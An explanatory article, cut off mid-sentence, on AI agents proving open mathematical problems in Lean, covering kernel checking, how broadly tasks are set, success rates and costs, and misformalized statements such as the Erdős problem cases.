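# Open-ended AI research in formal mathematics: what machine-checked proofs allow people to delegate

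## Machine-checked proofs and what it means to delegate mathematics

A proof assistant is software that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and checks that every step of a proof follows from what came before. Most current AI mathematics uses one called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013. Its users share a library, Mathlib, whose definitions and theorems anyone can build on. In June 2026 Lean's developers counted more than 270,000 theorems in it, from over 750 contributors. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the library covers much of an undergraduate degree and a good deal of graduate mathematics.

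For years people wrote machine-checked proofs by hand, slowly, and mostly to confirm results they already believed. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem whose proof had left "some small lingering doubts". A team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean and made only minor corrections. According to Lean's developers, the team did this without fully understanding the argument. AI agents (language models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line) now write Lean proofs too, including proofs of statements that nobody had settled before. A person can therefore give an agent a problem and accept its answer without following the reasoning. How much people can safely delegate depends on exactly what the software checks, as a very small proof can show.

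### A small proof in Lean

The theorem below is adapted from Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*. It is the trivial fact that if a and b are both true, then "a and b and a" is true.

```lean
theorem tiny (a b : Prop) (ha : a) (hb : b) : a ∧ b ∧ a := by
  apply And.intro   -- goals left: a, and also b ∧ a
  exact ha          -- goals left: b ∧ a
  apply And.intro   -- goals left: b, and also a
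  exact hb          -- goals left: a
  exact ha          -- no goals left
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It introduces two propositions, a and b. It gives the name `ha` to the assumption that a holds and `hb` to the assumption that b holds. The claim to prove comes after its last colon, and ∧ means "and".

The lines after `by` are tactics, commands for building a proof. While the author works, Lean displays the goals, which are the statements still to be proved. At the start, the only goal is the whole claim. The tactic `apply And.intro` splits this goal into two, because to prove "X and Y" it is enough to prove X and to prove Y. Then `exact ha` closes the first goal, because `ha` is the assumption that a holds. If the author had typed `exact hb` there, Lean would have stopped with an error. After five lines, no goals remain and the proof is complete.

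An author who cannot yet prove a goal may write `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean gives a warning and continues as though the goal were proved, so the author can plan a long proof by stating the intermediate claims first and proving them later. Open problems are written in Lean the same way, as a full statement with `sorry` where the proof should be. A finished proof contains no `sorry`, but one may remain in a distant lemma that the theorem depends on, and the editor will still show a check mark beside the theorem.

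Lean therefore records each `sorry` as an axiom, a statement that the proof takes for granted, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. For the theorem above, the list is empty. Serious mathematics usually needs some of the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. One makes equivalent propositions equal, another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets related objects count as one object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. *The Lean Language Reference* calls these three benign. If `sorryAx` appears in the list, the proof or something it relies on is unfinished. Any other name means either that the proof relies on Lean's compiler to do a calculation or that somebody added an assumption, in which case the theorem is only as reliable as that assumption.

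Tactics produce a proof term, an expression that spells out the argument in Lean's basic logic. Here the term is little more than `⟨ha, hb, ha⟩`, the three pieces of evidence in order. A small core program called the kernel, not the tactic, decides whether the proof is correct by checking that term, which is its only job according to Lean's manual. Even if a tactic is full of bugs or a language model chose it by guessing, the worst that should happen is that the kernel rejects the result.

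This is why a proof can be checked without trusting its author. A human referee gives some credit to a good reputation and skims steps that look routine, while the kernel checks every step the same way, whoever wrote the proof. Lean's manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", alongside code written to trick the user, and describes stricter checks for that class. Kernels occasionally have faults, and a good way to find them is to run a second, separately written kernel and see whether the two disagree. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one that can check all of Mathlib and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original.

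A person still has to read the statement. The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the code before `:=`, but checking the proof can't show whether that code means what a mathematician had in mind.

### Why finding a proof is slow and checking it is fast

Suppose a proof has thirty steps, with ten plausible moves at each step. Someone searching for the proof faces 10³⁰ possible sequences, while someone checking it reads only one. Real searches are harder, because the decisive step is often a construction or an intermediate claim that nobody would have listed as a plausible move.

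The unit distance problem is a good example. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number is at most $n^{1+o(1)}$, meaning it grows only slightly faster than n. Mathematicians generally believed this for eighty years. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using ideas from algebraic number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), no one had successfully applied those ideas to the problem before.

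Checking involves no such choices. The kernel goes through the steps in order and tests whether each one follows from the earlier ones. This typically takes minutes, or hours for a very large proof, and the time grows with the proof's length and any heavy calculation inside it.

All of this holds only for formal proofs. A proof in ordinary prose can be very hard to check. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The argument needed repairs and eventually ran to more than 500 pages, and it was not formally verified until November 2026, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported. Formal proofs are easier to check, but someone must first write them in Lean, which can take a lot of work. The unit distance counterexample took 18 pages of prose and 1.2 million lines of Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026)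 attributes the difference mainly to a deep theorem that the paper could cite but the Lean version had to derive, because Mathlib did not yet contain it.

AI has very quickly reduced the time it takes to formalize a proof. In early September 2026, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Quanta Magazine reported that by November 9 the company could do it in 30 hours.

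When agents write proofs in Lean, failed attempts cost money but take hardly any of experts' time. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gave five models 68 hard open problems, with one attempt at each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, one after 15 hours and $218 of computing, the other after 16 hours and $247. The other four models solved none. In looser follow-up runs with bigger budgets, the same model brought its total to five. The attempts together cost over $220,000, nearly all of it spent on failures, including 172 attempts at problems that stayed unsolved. No mathematician had to check those 172 attempts for mistakes, as someone would have if the proofs had been in prose. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, complained to Quanta Magazine about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages, saying "no human has read it, and no human is going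 to read it".

### Freedom of means and freedom of goal

Because the software rejects bad proofs, it matters much less how an agent finds a good one. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the agent gets a conjecture already written in Lean and must prove it or its negation. The agent has *freedom of means*, which means that the theorem is fixed but the agent can use any method until it reaches a limit of $300 or 72 hours. It has a command line, programming tools and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, and it can delegate parts of the work to other agents. A tool called Comparator then accepts the submission only if it proves the identical statement, from permitted axioms, with a proof that passes the kernel.

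An agent has *freedom of goal* when it chooses what to prove. Someone might ask for something new about primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which no member divides another, and leave the rest to the agent. The kernel is as reliable on these theorems as on any others, but a theorem may be trivial or fifty years old, or its Lean statement may differ from the accompanying English sentence. When a person fixes the goal, people can check for most of these problems once, on a single statement before the search starts, but when the agent picks the goal, they have to check every result. Comparator, for example, needs a trusted copy of the statement to compare with the submission. If the agent wrote the statement, there is no trusted copy until a person has read and approved it.

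A *broad mandate* is a task that lets the agent choose the goal, the steps, or both. A *narrow mandate* fixes the goal and the permitted steps in advance. The Epoch AI test is broad in its means and narrow in its goal. The reverse is also possible, as when an agent may pick any conjecture but must use a prescribed method.

The two are harder to tell apart when the list of goals is long. Liu recounts that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, roughly half of them unverified at the time, from about 4,000 attempted problems. Even if people chose every problem on such a list, nobody knows beforehand which ones will produce an answer, and somebody has to sort through the output afterwards, so the arrangement begins to look a lot like freedom of goal.

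The agent's freedom to choose its methods still needs limits, because the kernel checks only the proof and not what the agent did while looking for it, such as which programs it ran or what it tried to reach over a network. Epoch AI restricts the agent separately by running it in an isolated container with no network access.

### The Erdős problems

Many of the results so far concern problems from Erdős (1913–1996), who posed thousands of them in papers and letters, often with a cash prize of $10 to several thousand dollars. In 2023 Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them on a website, at first for private use. Where Erdős had been vague, Bloom had to decide on the most sensible version of the question.

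Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* counted 1,221 problems in the site's database on October 17, 2026, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were not. The database recorded a solution in Lean for 318 problems. The number of unresolved problems has barely changed since September 2025, when it was 640, but only because the list has grown by 229 since then. The resolved share rose from 35.5 to 47.2 percent. That rise includes human work and old solutions found in the literature, so it does not measure AI's contribution alone. The October figure is probably also out of date, since Willems found only one change to "resolved" in the preceding 38 days, a period that includes OpenAI's mass release. By October 29, Epoch AI listed solutions to 17 of its 68 hard problems, all of which had been open in August.

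The Erdős problems suit AI systems partly because most of them belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas of mathematics. The problems are also collected in one place, and Google DeepMind maintains an open library, Formal Conjectures, that states many of them in Lean, so an agent can start without anyone translating the question first. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that in one large trial, a DeepMind agent resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars per problem.

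Some Erdős problems became central to whole fields, while others remained unsolved because hardly anyone had looked at them. A count of solved problems is therefore not very informative, so Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick out the 68 that seemed both difficult and important.

AI has also gone well beyond this list. In July 2025, models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A year later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude Fable 5, disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial maps have an inverse, in three dimensions and above. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs, including the existence of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense. In September, its agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid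 flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the same breakdown can happen without the force. They released it with about 600,000 lines of Lean but without its numerical part. On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Liu gives the full chronology.

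This record raises two questions. The first is whether easy checking makes it safe to give an agent wide freedom and accept whatever passes the checker. The second is whether the same arrangement can work in the empirical sciences, where a conclusion about a drug or a material can follow logically from its assumptions and still be wrong, because the assumptions may be false and have to be tested by experiment.

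## Choosing how wide a task to give the agent

People who give an agent a mathematical task decide how much of it to leave open. They can give the agent a single theorem to prove, a catalogue of open problems, or no question at all. A wider task can produce results nobody thought to ask for, but it also leaves people with more to read and judge.

### Five widths of task

In the narrowest task, a person states one theorem and the agent looks for its proof. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that pairs a language model with Lean, did this for a problem from a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green, about whether two particular families of functions are the same. Chaudhuri recounts that the agent first settled a version with real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical calculation produced a likely counterexample to the complex-valued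 version. The team stated in Lean that this example refutes the conjecture, and the agent proved it. A task this narrow suits people who already have good reason to believe the statement, because if they are wrong, the agent will use its whole budget looking for a proof that does not exist.

Letting the agent prove *or disprove* the statement removes that risk. FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI's test on 68 hard open problems, works this way. One of its problems concerns coloring infinite graphs (networks of points joined by links) so that no link joins two points of the same color. Erdős and two colleagues considered graphs in which every finite piece can be colored with two colors after deleting only a few links. They suspected that some of these graphs would still need infinitely many colors overall, however few deletions were allowed. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that three colors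 are always enough if the number of deletions allowed grows slowly enough with the size of the piece. An agent asked only to prove what Erdős expected could not have succeeded.

The person setting this kind of task does not need to know the answer, but the question must have a yes-or-no answer. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of colors needed to color the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so Epoch AI had to turn the problem into three conjectures, one for each number.

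A wider task asks the agent to find a value and prove that it works. The best example is from optimization, where anchored gradient descent-ascent solves problems in which one party tries to make a quantity small while another tries to make it large. The method moves both parties a little at a time while pulling them back toward their starting point. How fast it converges depends on the step schedule, the formula that sets the size of each move. DeepMind's researchers stated the convergence guarantee they wanted as a Lean theorem and marked the schedule as editable by the agent, AlphaProof Nexus. The agent found a new schedule and proved that it makes the error shrink in proportion to 1/t after t steps, a faster rate than the earlier bound guaranteed.

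These three tasks differ in what the person leaves blank. Here `P` is a conjecture and `??`, which is not real Lean notation, marks a blank.

```lean
theorem prove_it  : P        := by sorry  -- agent writes the proof
theorem settle_it : ?? ↔ P   := by sorry  -- agent also puts True or False for ??
theorem find_it   : Good ??  := by sorry  -- agent also puts a value for ??
```

AlphaProof Nexus uses the form in the middle line for open conjectures, as Adamczewski explains in *OEIS Open* (2026). In the last line, whether the result is worth anything depends entirely on `Good`, the condition the value has to meet. If a person writes `Good` too loosely, the agent can return a worthless value with a valid proof.

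The agent can also work through a list of problems. DeepMind ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 formal statements of Erdős problems then in its Formal Conjectures library, and stopped each search after 3,000 rounds if it had found no proof. People didn't have to guess which problems the agent could solve, but they did have to supply the formal statements and decide when a search should stop. After each success, experts checked that the Lean statement matched the original question.

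For a second list, the team also delegated part of the selection. It started from 2,649 open conjectures in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and told the language model Gemini to pick 500 that were interesting, not famous, and good candidates for automatic proof. Eight dropped out for technical reasons, leaving 492. Over the Thanksgiving weekend of 2026, volunteers used their own AI subscriptions to work on a public list of problems. Tom's Guide covered the results in *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems*.

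In the widest task, the agent also chooses the questions. Programs have proposed conjectures for decades. One of them, Graffiti, compares numerical properties of graphs and proposes inequalities that hold in all the examples it has stored. In 1996 it conjectured a bound on how many endpoints a tree connecting all the points of a graph can have. Thirty years later, AlphaProof Nexus proved it. Chaudhuri mentions the possibility of pairing a system that proposes conjectures with one that proves them.

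DeepMind has come closer to this in its work on the graph reconstruction conjecture, the idea that a graph can be recovered from all the smaller graphs made by deleting one of its points. Experiments with AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by repeated variation and selection, helped researchers formulate two variants of the conjecture, and AlphaProof Nexus proved one of them. People still decided which variants to pursue. That is their main contribution to a task this wide, because a program can produce true inequalities about graphs indefinitely, and most of them will be uninteresting.

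### Why the famous results had fixed goals

In most of the results that made headlines, people fixed the goal and left the method open. The unit distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis were all well known long before language models existed. So was the problem of finding Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and two colleagues, working with Claude, found Hadamard matrices of twelve sizes for which none had been known. According to Liu, the smallest of the twelve, with 668 rows, had been the smallest open case since 2005. The task was to find a value, and anyone with a computer can check the answer by comparing the rows.

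OpenAI's mass release of October 2026 also fits the pattern. The company said most of the results came from a single prompt given to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026).

The agent is not always free to choose its method. Alpöge, for example, directed Claude through a 108-page construction that puts complex-number coordinates on the six-dimensional sphere. A goal that looks fixed can also shift during the work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, in the October release, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. An agent that settles a special case has in effect chosen a smaller goal, and someone then has to judge whether the smaller result is worth having.

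Some partial results are clearly valuable. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part exactly 1/2. One of the October papers proves that none has real part above 7/8. Earlier work had excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie. The number theorist Frank Calegari remarked that no one had imagined a result this strong without a proof of the full hypothesis. That proof came six weeks later.

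Fixed goals are prominent partly because mathematicians recognize the solution of a famous problem at once, while the value of a good new question may take years to become clear. The record is therefore little evidence of whether agents are bad at choosing questions, and mostly reflects how hard that ability is to score. Epoch AI points out in its benchmark paper that FrontierMath Erdős measures how well agents solve problems, not how well they find them. It quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right lemma than to prove it.

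An agent given a fixed theorem to prove also has to discover lemmas, but nobody needs to judge them. A lemma that helps prove the theorem is good enough, and one that doesn't wastes only some computing time.

### How often agents succeed

Success rates vary widely with the list of problems. AlphaProof Nexus settled 9 of its 353 Erdős statements, or 2.5 percent. Epoch AI found that the nine belong to seven numbered problems, because two of the problems each contributed two parts. Four of the seven are clearly settled, one of them through a stronger result about a variant. A fifth counts as solved once one decides what "density" means in the question. The other two are still open, because the agent proved only two of three parts of one and a variant of the other. Aletheia, another DeepMind agent, settled four open problems on its own in a study of 700.

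The OEIS conjectures were easier. AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of the 492. Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, later gave the same conjectures to newer general-purpose models with a few simple tools and a limit of $50 each, and Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147. Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random sample of 100, with the limit raised to $200. Probably few mathematicians had tried most of these conjectures. One author, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 percent of them, and almost half are about sequences whose entries in the encyclopedia list no references or links.

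FrontierMath Erdős is much harder by design. Thomas Bloom included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He also tried to choose problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another. The Formal Conjectures library already had Lean statements for 50 of the 68 conjectures. Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation.

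In the first results, from September 1, 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of Bloom's 68 problems, a score of 3 percent, and four models, including Claude Fable 5, solved none. Fable 5 had settled 44 of 100 OEIS conjectures with a limit of $200 per problem, lower than the $300 it had for Bloom's list. We can therefore learn very little about a model from its success rate without knowing which problems it was given.

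OpenAI attempted about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts in its October release cover 372 of them, or 9 percent. OpenAI described 63 percent of those 372 as fully solved, which would be about 6 percent of the problems it attempted. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the 372 results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

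OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release because of a single sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error ruined the argument of one paper and a construction that two others depended on. Errors can spread this way whenever an agent builds some of its results on others. The same release contains a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions, and this proof relies on two other new papers in the release. OpenAI also repaired fourteen more manuscripts, and Liu says that a checking agent he helped to build found mistakes in eleven of the preprints.

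| Task | Attempted | Settled | Limit or reported cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős statements | 353 | 9 (2.5%) | a few hundred dollars per solved problem | Chaudhuri |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 (9%) | about $10 per solved conjecture | Adamczewski |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same conjectures | 492 | 147 (30%) | limit of $50 each | Adamczewski |
| Claude Fable 5, random sample of these | 100 | 44 (44%) | limit of $200 each | Adamczewski |
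| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 (3%) | limit of $300 each | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372, some only in part (9%) | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | Leech and colleagues |

### Successes without a count of attempts

Suppose two companies each announce ten solved problems, but one tried twelve and the other tried 4,000. The announcements look the same, but a mathematician with a problem to solve should expect very different things from the two systems. The number of solutions also depends on spending. In Adamczewski's tests, the share of conjectures that a model settled rose by roughly ten percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending, so a company with a weaker model can announce more results than a competitor by spending more.

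The mathematician Terence Tao discussed this problem in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, which he later published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). He observed that the evidence about AI and open problems had mostly "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions", and he named four shortcomings:

- **Reporting bias.** Companies announce their successes and not their failures, so nobody can work out a success rate.
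- **Costs.** They often do not disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used.
- **Human help.** Outsiders cannot tell how far skilled mathematicians steered the search.
- **Contamination.** It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature that the model learned from.

Epoch AI adds that nobody had compared different models on the same problems. Its benchmark deals with most of this by fixing the list of problems, the budget and the tools in advance and reporting every failure. To limit contamination, it uses only problems that were open in August 2026.

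OpenAI said that it had spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten results of August 2026. That was a generous disclosure, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems had taken $2,000 without yielding a solution. The price is remarkably low if there were none, but 500 such failures would raise the cost to about $100,000 per result.

The October release was more open. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on attempted problems, estimates of computing, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the prompts for only those ten, which leaves Tao's question about human help mostly unanswered. They also compare the 9 percent success rate with the 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rate may be lower because the 4,000 problems were harder, because the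 model had less time for each, or because the earlier list was a favorable one. Outsiders cannot tell which without both lists and both budgets.

A success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts, which some reports leave out. 新智元's *全球AI数学大会战！48小时攻破2400道难题，幕后竟是18岁少年* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Thanksgiving effort, gives about 2,400 problems solved in 48 hours on a platform that listed more than 50,000. That is about 5 percent of the list, but the volunteers' agents may have tried only a fraction of it, or tried the same problems many times. The 17 solved problems that Epoch AI listed on October 29 have the same limitation. A quarter of Bloom's list had been solved in about two months, with many of the solutions coming from OpenAI's October release. This shows that the problems were within reach of AI, but it can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 3 percent, because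 nobody outside knows how many attempts those solutions took.

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Tao co-wrote, recommends that anyone reporting a result also disclose the exact target, tools, resources and human help involved. It treats a benchmark score and a claim to have solved an open research problem as different kinds of achievement that need different evidence.

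### What one solved problem costs

Published prices usually cover only the attempts that worked. DeepMind reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem for its Erdős solutions, but as Chaudhuri acknowledges, that figure leaves out the 344 statements that weren't solved. If each failure cost the same as a success, the full price per solution would be about 39 times as high. The failures probably cost more, since they ran until the search was abandoned. In Adamczewski's larger test, Claude Opus 4.8 cost an average of $10 for each conjecture it settled. If each of the 345 it failed to settle used up the $50 limit, the full cost was about $127 per solution. The three hours of computing per result that OpenAI reported in October would become about 32 hours if the problems without a result took equally long.

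FrontierMath Erdős allows a more exact calculation. GPT-6 Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247. Counting the other 66 attempts as failures at $300 each adds $19,800, for a total of $20,265. That is about $10,100 per solved problem, more than forty times the average cost of a successful attempt.

Epoch AI actually spent more because of a pricing mistake. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices when the test ran, so Epoch AI measured spending at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had actually used between $545 and $572. With the extra budget, the model also solved a third problem, for $405, but Epoch AI left this solution out of the score because it had gone over the limit. On these figures, the run cost about $37,000 and produced three solutions, or roughly $12,000 each, so the mistake changes the price per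 solution less than one might expect.

The third problem was the oldest on the list. In 1931, Erdős asked how small the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers can be if every subset must have a different sum. The powers of two have this property, and he conjectured that no set could improve on them by more than a constant factor. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that large enough sets can improve on them by any factor.

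The chance of success varied widely between problems, so an average of $10,000 per solution is not a price at which anyone can buy the solution to a hard problem. In Epoch AI's repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved one of its two benchmark problems all six times, for between $47 and $271, and the other all four times. It solved two further problems in one attempt out of three each, for $363 and $617. Of the 63 problems that the model never solved, Epoch AI tried 56 at least twice. Success was therefore close to certain for a couple of problems and had a chance close to zero for most of the rest, so another $10,000 spent on the same list would largely have bought the same two solutions again.

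Spending more did help, but at a much worse rate. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and settled five problems, or about $44,000 each. That average is little guide for someone who cares about one particular problem, because the agent may solve it for $50 or never solve it. It is more useful to someone who has a long list of problems and will be happy with a solution to any of them.

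## Writing the question so that a proof answers it

Before an agent can look for a machine-checked proof, somebody has to write the question in Lean, and the kernel cannot check whether the Lean statement means what its author intended. A statement that doesn't is called a *misformalization*. An agent can prove one correctly without answering the intended question.

### How a careless statement becomes easy to prove

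Suppose someone wants to write in Lean that the square root of 2 is a fraction, a claim that mathematicians have known to be false since antiquity. If √2 equals x/y, then x² = 2y², so the author asks for positive whole numbers x and y with x² − 2y² = 0. No such numbers exist, yet Lean accepts this proof:

```lean
theorem sqrt_two_is_a_fraction :
    ∃ x y : ℕ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ x^2 - 2 * y^2 = 0 :=
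  ⟨1, 1, by norm_num⟩   -- take x = 1 and y = 1
```

The minus sign causes the problem. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers ℕ (0, 1, 2 and so on) has to return another natural number, so 2 − 3 equals 0. With x = y = 1, the expression becomes 1 − 2, which is also 0. If the author replaces ℕ with ℤ, the integers, then 1 − 2 is −1 and the proof fails.

Division has a similar convention. A Lean function must return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets x/0 to 0. This causes no contradiction, because theorems that need a nonzero divisor include that as a hypothesis. But the conjecture that some number x satisfies 1/x = 0, which is false in ordinary mathematics, is true in Lean because x = 0 satisfies it.

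*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) reports such a slip in a language model's attempt to formalize a fast method of multiplication. The model wrote the seventh root of 12 as `(12 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 7)`. Lean treated 1/7 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0, so the expression equaled 1 instead of about 1.43.

A statement can also become trivial to prove because its hypotheses contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about a repeating sequence in which N was meant to be the shortest period. The Lean version required that no number below N be a period, including zero. Every sequence repeats with period zero, so no sequence met the condition, and a prover could prove the statement without solving the intended problem.

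Other mistakes make a statement harder to prove. Leaving out a hypothesis strengthens a theorem, often so much that it becomes false, while adding an extra one weakens it, so that a proof no longer covers every case its author cared about.

### Where the mistakes come from

The best record of these errors comes from DeepMind's Formal Conjectures library, which now holds 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open conjectures. Its maintainers have corrected 291 misformalizations, and *Formal Conjectures* (2026) sorts them by cause.

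| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean parses the code in an unexpected way | 9 | In Erdős problem 1054, a misplaced bracket changed what a limit applied to |
| A Lean definition behaves in an unexpected way | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" included the zeros above a polynomial's degree, so no polynomial qualified |
| The translation drops or changes part of the text | 140 | Erdős problem 944 asks whether a certain graph exists, but the code fixed the set of points in advance |
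| The source leaves a convention unsaid | 23 | Ben Green's problem 58 concerns large N, but the code covered every N |
| A later source misreports the question | 15 | For Erdős problem 918, one paper had "at most" a certain number of colors and another had exactly that number |
| The source itself contains a mathematical error | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

The top three rows account for 87 percent of the cases. Someone fluent in Lean can find those by comparing the code with the text. The other 39 are harder to find because the code may match the text exactly, so only someone who knows the subject will notice that the text is wrong or incomplete.

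Writing a question in Lean can also improve it. Erdős problem 978 is whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, infinitely many values of f are not divisible by the (k−2)th power of any prime. After several attempts to formalize it, contributors realized that the question needed more conditions. For instance, the answer is obviously no if the (k−2)th power of one prime divides every value of f. The website now includes these conditions.

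### Valid proofs that missed the intended question

In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, a Lean prover built by the company Harmonic, and it returned a complete proof. The problem starts with a few bases d, such as 3, 4 and 7, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 does here. The question is whether every large enough whole number can be written as a sum of numbers, at most one from each base, that use only the digits 0 and 1 in their base.

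This version has a short proof. When the powers of all the bases are listed in order (1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on), the condition on the bases guarantees that each entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it, which is enough to reach every whole number. The original question, which Erdős and three colleagues posed in 1996, is harder. The bases have no common factor, and the last digit in each base, or the last several digits, must be 0. This removes the 1s from the list, so the argument no longer works.

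Aristotle had proved the version on the website but not the harder one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count this as a misformalization that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. The Lean code also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but according to *Formal Conjectures* the proof never used it. The problem came from a discrepancy between the website and the 1996 paper, so even a perfect translation of the website's text into Lean would have led to the same result.

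Problem 125 asks whether sums of the same kind of number, using only bases 3 and 4, have positive density. The density of a set is the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to it, as N grows. The *natural* density exists only if this share approaches a limit. If the share keeps rising and falling, the *lower* density is the lowest level it keeps returning to, and the *upper* density is the highest. If the question is about natural density, the answer can be no even for a large set, because a set whose share never settles has no natural density.

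Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues report that AlphaProof Nexus first solved problem 125 and part (i) of problem 741 with "density" taken as natural density. Problem 741(i) asks whether a set can be split into two parts so that the sums of pairs within each part still have positive density. After the wording changed to lower density in problem 125 and upper density in 741(i), the agent solved both again. For problem 125, it proved that the lower density is zero, using powers of 3 that lie close to powers of 4. The ambiguity therefore led to some extra computing but did not stop the agent from solving either problem.

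The wording of a problem may not make clear which version its author meant. On Ben Green's problem 57, the agent first settled the real-valued version, but Green meant the complex-valued one, which turned out to fail for functions on a group with just three elements. The team learned which version he meant only because he told them. Erdős is dead, so nobody can ask him what he meant in his problems.

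In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct answer misses the intended question. They gave 700 open Erdős problems to DeepMind's agent Aletheia, which wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, and mathematicians graded 200 candidate solutions. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Most of the other 50 failed because nobody had told Aletheia the conventions of the website listing the problems, such as which of two meanings of "completeness" applied. For problem 75, the website had accurately copied a question that Erdős himself had misstated in a paper.

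Writing the question in Lean forces someone to choose a convention, and other people can then see the choice and object to it. Feng and colleagues' conclusion that formal verification cannot help with any of this is therefore a little too strong, but Lean cannot show which convention Erdős intended.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes statement

OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down started an argument about its formal statement, and the people involved disagree about several things. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar prize for the problem. Its official description, by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four statements and asks for a proof of any one. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow stays smooth if no outside force acts on it. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI's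 *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company's agents proved both C and D, and that the company does not intend to claim the prize.

OpenAI took the formal statement from the Formal Conjectures library instead of writing its own. According to the library's maintainers, it changed only technical details such as imports and notation. This makes it very unlikely that anyone shaped the statement to suit the proof.

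Liu nevertheless reports a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one, citing *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue more narrowly that the Lean proof does not verify the written one, because the two differ in places. They accept that the Lean code shows "that the theorem is correct" and do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

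One of their examples is an estimate about a function F. Let N be the operation of taking a derivative in a certain fixed direction, and let N⁻¹ undo it. The estimate bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F by those of F:

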